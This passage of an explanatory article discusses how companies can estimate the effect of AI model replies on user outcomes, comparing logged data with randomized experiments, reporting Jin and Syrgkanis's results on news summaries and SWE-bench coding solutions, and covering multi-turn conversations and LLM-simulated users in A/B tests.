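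4. Once the context and the model are fixed, nothing hidden about the user affects the reply. This limits the theorem to a single request and reply.
5. The contexts in the experiment are representative of those in which the company will use the model.

The first and fourth assumptions together mean that, among users in the experiment with the same context, hidden traits are unrelated to the reply they receive. The average rating of a reply is then its causal effect and doesn't reflect differences between the users who received it. The third assumption lets the company apply this score to later use, the second lets it average the score over replayed replies, and the fifth lets it average over contexts. Jin and Syrgkanis also assume that a model affects the outcome only through its reply, which would be false if users rated a model higher for its speed or its famous name.

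### What the log can add

The log can make the experiment's estimate more precise, but it can't correct the experiment. At the first support desk, the log-based estimate of a useless phrase's effect is 27.1 points, with a standard error of 2.9. A randomised test with 100 chats in each group would be right on average, but with a standard error of 6.5 points.

A weighted average of the two has the smallest expected error when the log gets only 5% of the weight, which reduces the typical error from 6.5 points to 6.3. If the log's bias were only 3 points, the log's best weight would be 71% and the typical error would be 3.5 points. How much the log helps therefore depends on its bias, which the company can learn about only from the experiment.

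Jin and Syrgkanis compare six ways of estimating the scoring rule. Two use a single source, and the other four use the log in different ways to support the experiment. The researchers first tested these methods on summaries that 20 systems wrote of 48 difficult news articles. A language model judged each summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and four simulated types of user gave these qualities different weights. The researchers simulated the log and the experiment by sampling from this pool, so they could vary the size of each and how strongly a user's type affected the choice of system.

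Each method then recommended a system for each new article. Regret is the difference in score between the best system and the recommended one. The table covers 48 combinations of settings. Its last column shows how much higher a method's regret was, on average, than the best method's in the same setting.

| Method | How it works | Average rank | Excess regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI | Fits the log and the experiment together, choosing the log's weight by testing on held-out randomized data | 2.04 | 4.8% |
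| OBS-Only | Fits the log alone | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| EXP-Only | Fits the experiment alone | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Grounded | Fits the log, then learns a correction from the experiment | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| CVCI-Residual | Fits the log, then learns a correction from both sources | 4.40 | 24.0% |
| Representation-EXP | Uses extra labels in the log to reduce each text to a few features, then fits the experiment | 5.62 | 77.6% |

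Pooling the log and the experiment ranked best on average. Whether the log alone or the experiment alone did better depended on the number of randomized ratings. The next table gives their regret, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Logged ratings | Randomized ratings | Log alone | Experiment alone | Pooled (CVCI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0128 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0128 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
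| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0123 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0123 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

The log alone did better than 20 randomized ratings, and 200 randomized ratings did slightly better than the log. These gaps are small and noisy. The experiment-only method doesn't use the log, yet its regret with 20 ratings is 0.0170 in one row and 0.0140 in another, presumably because the researchers drew different examples. That difference is larger than most of the gaps between methods. In a separate comparison with 20 randomized and 20,000 logged ratings, the experiment-only method did best at the four highest of the six confounding levels.

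The results in the table use a smooth score, in which a slightly better summary earns a slightly higher reward. The researchers also tried a nearly pass-or-fail score that rewarded only excellent summaries. With that score, average regret was 0.0376 for the experiment alone, 0.0423 for the pooled method and about 0.048 for the log alone. Support logs usually record pass-or-fail outcomes such as resolution, so the second score may be more relevant to them.

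The log's good results also depend on how the researchers built it. All four types of user wanted the same qualities in different proportions, so a log of their choices was probably only mildly misleading. But a log like the one for the brief and thorough models would lead a company to recommend the wrong model to everyone.

Jin and Syrgkanis also simulated the ratings so that they knew the true value of every reply. With 20 randomized and 20,000 logged ratings, pooling had the lowest regret at all six levels of confounding. With 100 randomized and 2,000 logged ratings, methods that used the log did best at every level. When the log held 20,000 ratings instead, the experiment alone did best at five of the six. Its regret was the same with either log, so the methods that had done best at those five levels got worse with the larger one. The differences were tiny, but they would be expected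 if the larger log mainly made a biased answer more certain.

### The coding results

The second set of tests used real software problems from SWE-bench Verified and one stored solution per problem from each of several AI coding agents. The reward depended on whether the solution worked and on three measures of its form: its size, how localized its changes were and how closely it focused on the problem. The researchers varied how much weight the reward gave to whether the solution worked, and used 2,000 logged and 100 randomized ratings throughout.

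Representation-EXP, the worst method for summaries, was among the best here when the reward depended mainly on form. The best log-based methods did better once the weight on working solutions exceeded about a quarter of the maximum, and at the maximum its regret was 0.0415 higher than theirs. The features it had learned from the log described a solution's form, and they explained 35% of the variation in the reward when the weight on working solutions was lowest but only 8% when it was highest.

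A support desk could make the same mistake by reducing each reply to its length, politeness and tone. Those features might predict a customer's rating fairly well but omit whether the advice was correct.

In most of the coding settings, the two best methods were almost tied, so the results show more about when a method fails than about which one to choose. Neither the summaries nor the coding problems involved a live experiment with real users, and Jin and Syrgkanis recommend running one before deciding which model to deploy.

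### Conversations with several turns

The fourth assumption fails when a conversation continues after the first reply. Suppose two customers send the same opening message, and an AI agent asks both to restart their devices. The patient customer does so and reports back, while the impatient one repeats the complaint. The agent then thanks the patient customer for checking and apologizes to the impatient one. Its replies therefore depend on the customers' patience, even if the company assigned the model at random. A scoring rule learned from whole conversations would attribute the effect of that patience to the phrase "thanks for checking".

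Random assignment still gives a valid comparison of the two models' average outcomes. What it can't do is show which messages were responsible.

Replaying logged conversations also fails, because a new model may ask a different question in its first reply. The customer's stored answer then no longer fits, and nobody knows what the customer would have written instead. A company might have another language model play the customer. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, study a simpler version of this idea, in which a language model's responses replace people's in an A/B test. They show that calibrating these responses against human data can recover the average effect if certain conditions hold. One is surrogacy, which roughly means that the model's responses capture everything about the treatment that matters for the human outcome.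 Averaging several responses for each person reduces the error from the model's randomness.

In Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, calibration recovered the effect in the Upworthy data, but only with particular methods. Nobody can verify that the conditions for calibration hold for a new treatment, and they become less plausible the more the treatment differs from past experiments. Simulated customers are therefore least reliable for the unfamiliar replies that a company most needs to test.

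Randomizing single turns avoids this problem because real customers respond. When the agent reaches a chosen point in a chat, the company randomly picks one of two replies with known probabilities and logs the choice. Only chance then determines which reply customers with the same history get. Comparing their outcomes measures how the reply changes the final outcome, including through what the customer and the agent say afterwards.

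At the third hypothetical support desk, the company randomized the summaries but not the apologies, so it needed the g-formula and a record of each customer's mood. If it had also randomized the apologies, comparing chats that had both messages with chats that had neither would have given the correct 26 points, even without a record of mood.

This requires many more chats as the number of turns grows. With two options at each of ten turns, there are 1,024 possible sequences, so 100,000 chats would give about 98 examples of each. If the company instead randomized one turn per chat, it would have 10,000 chats for each turn and could measure the effect of each choice with a standard error of about one point. It would then know the effect of changing one message while the agent handled the rest as usual, but not which sequence of ten works best.

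Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend targeted interventions of this kind to fill the gaps in observational preference data. The company could start with a phrase whose large score has a doubtful cause, such as "glad that's sorted", and delete it from a random half of the replies in which an AI agent was about to write it. The resolution rate would be about the same in both halves, so the phrase's apparent benefit of 78 points would disappear, and nobody would need to record when the problem was fixed.

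That test covers only the moments when the agent would have used the phrase anyway. To measure the phrase's effect earlier in a chat, the company would have to tell some customers that their problem was solved when it wasn't.
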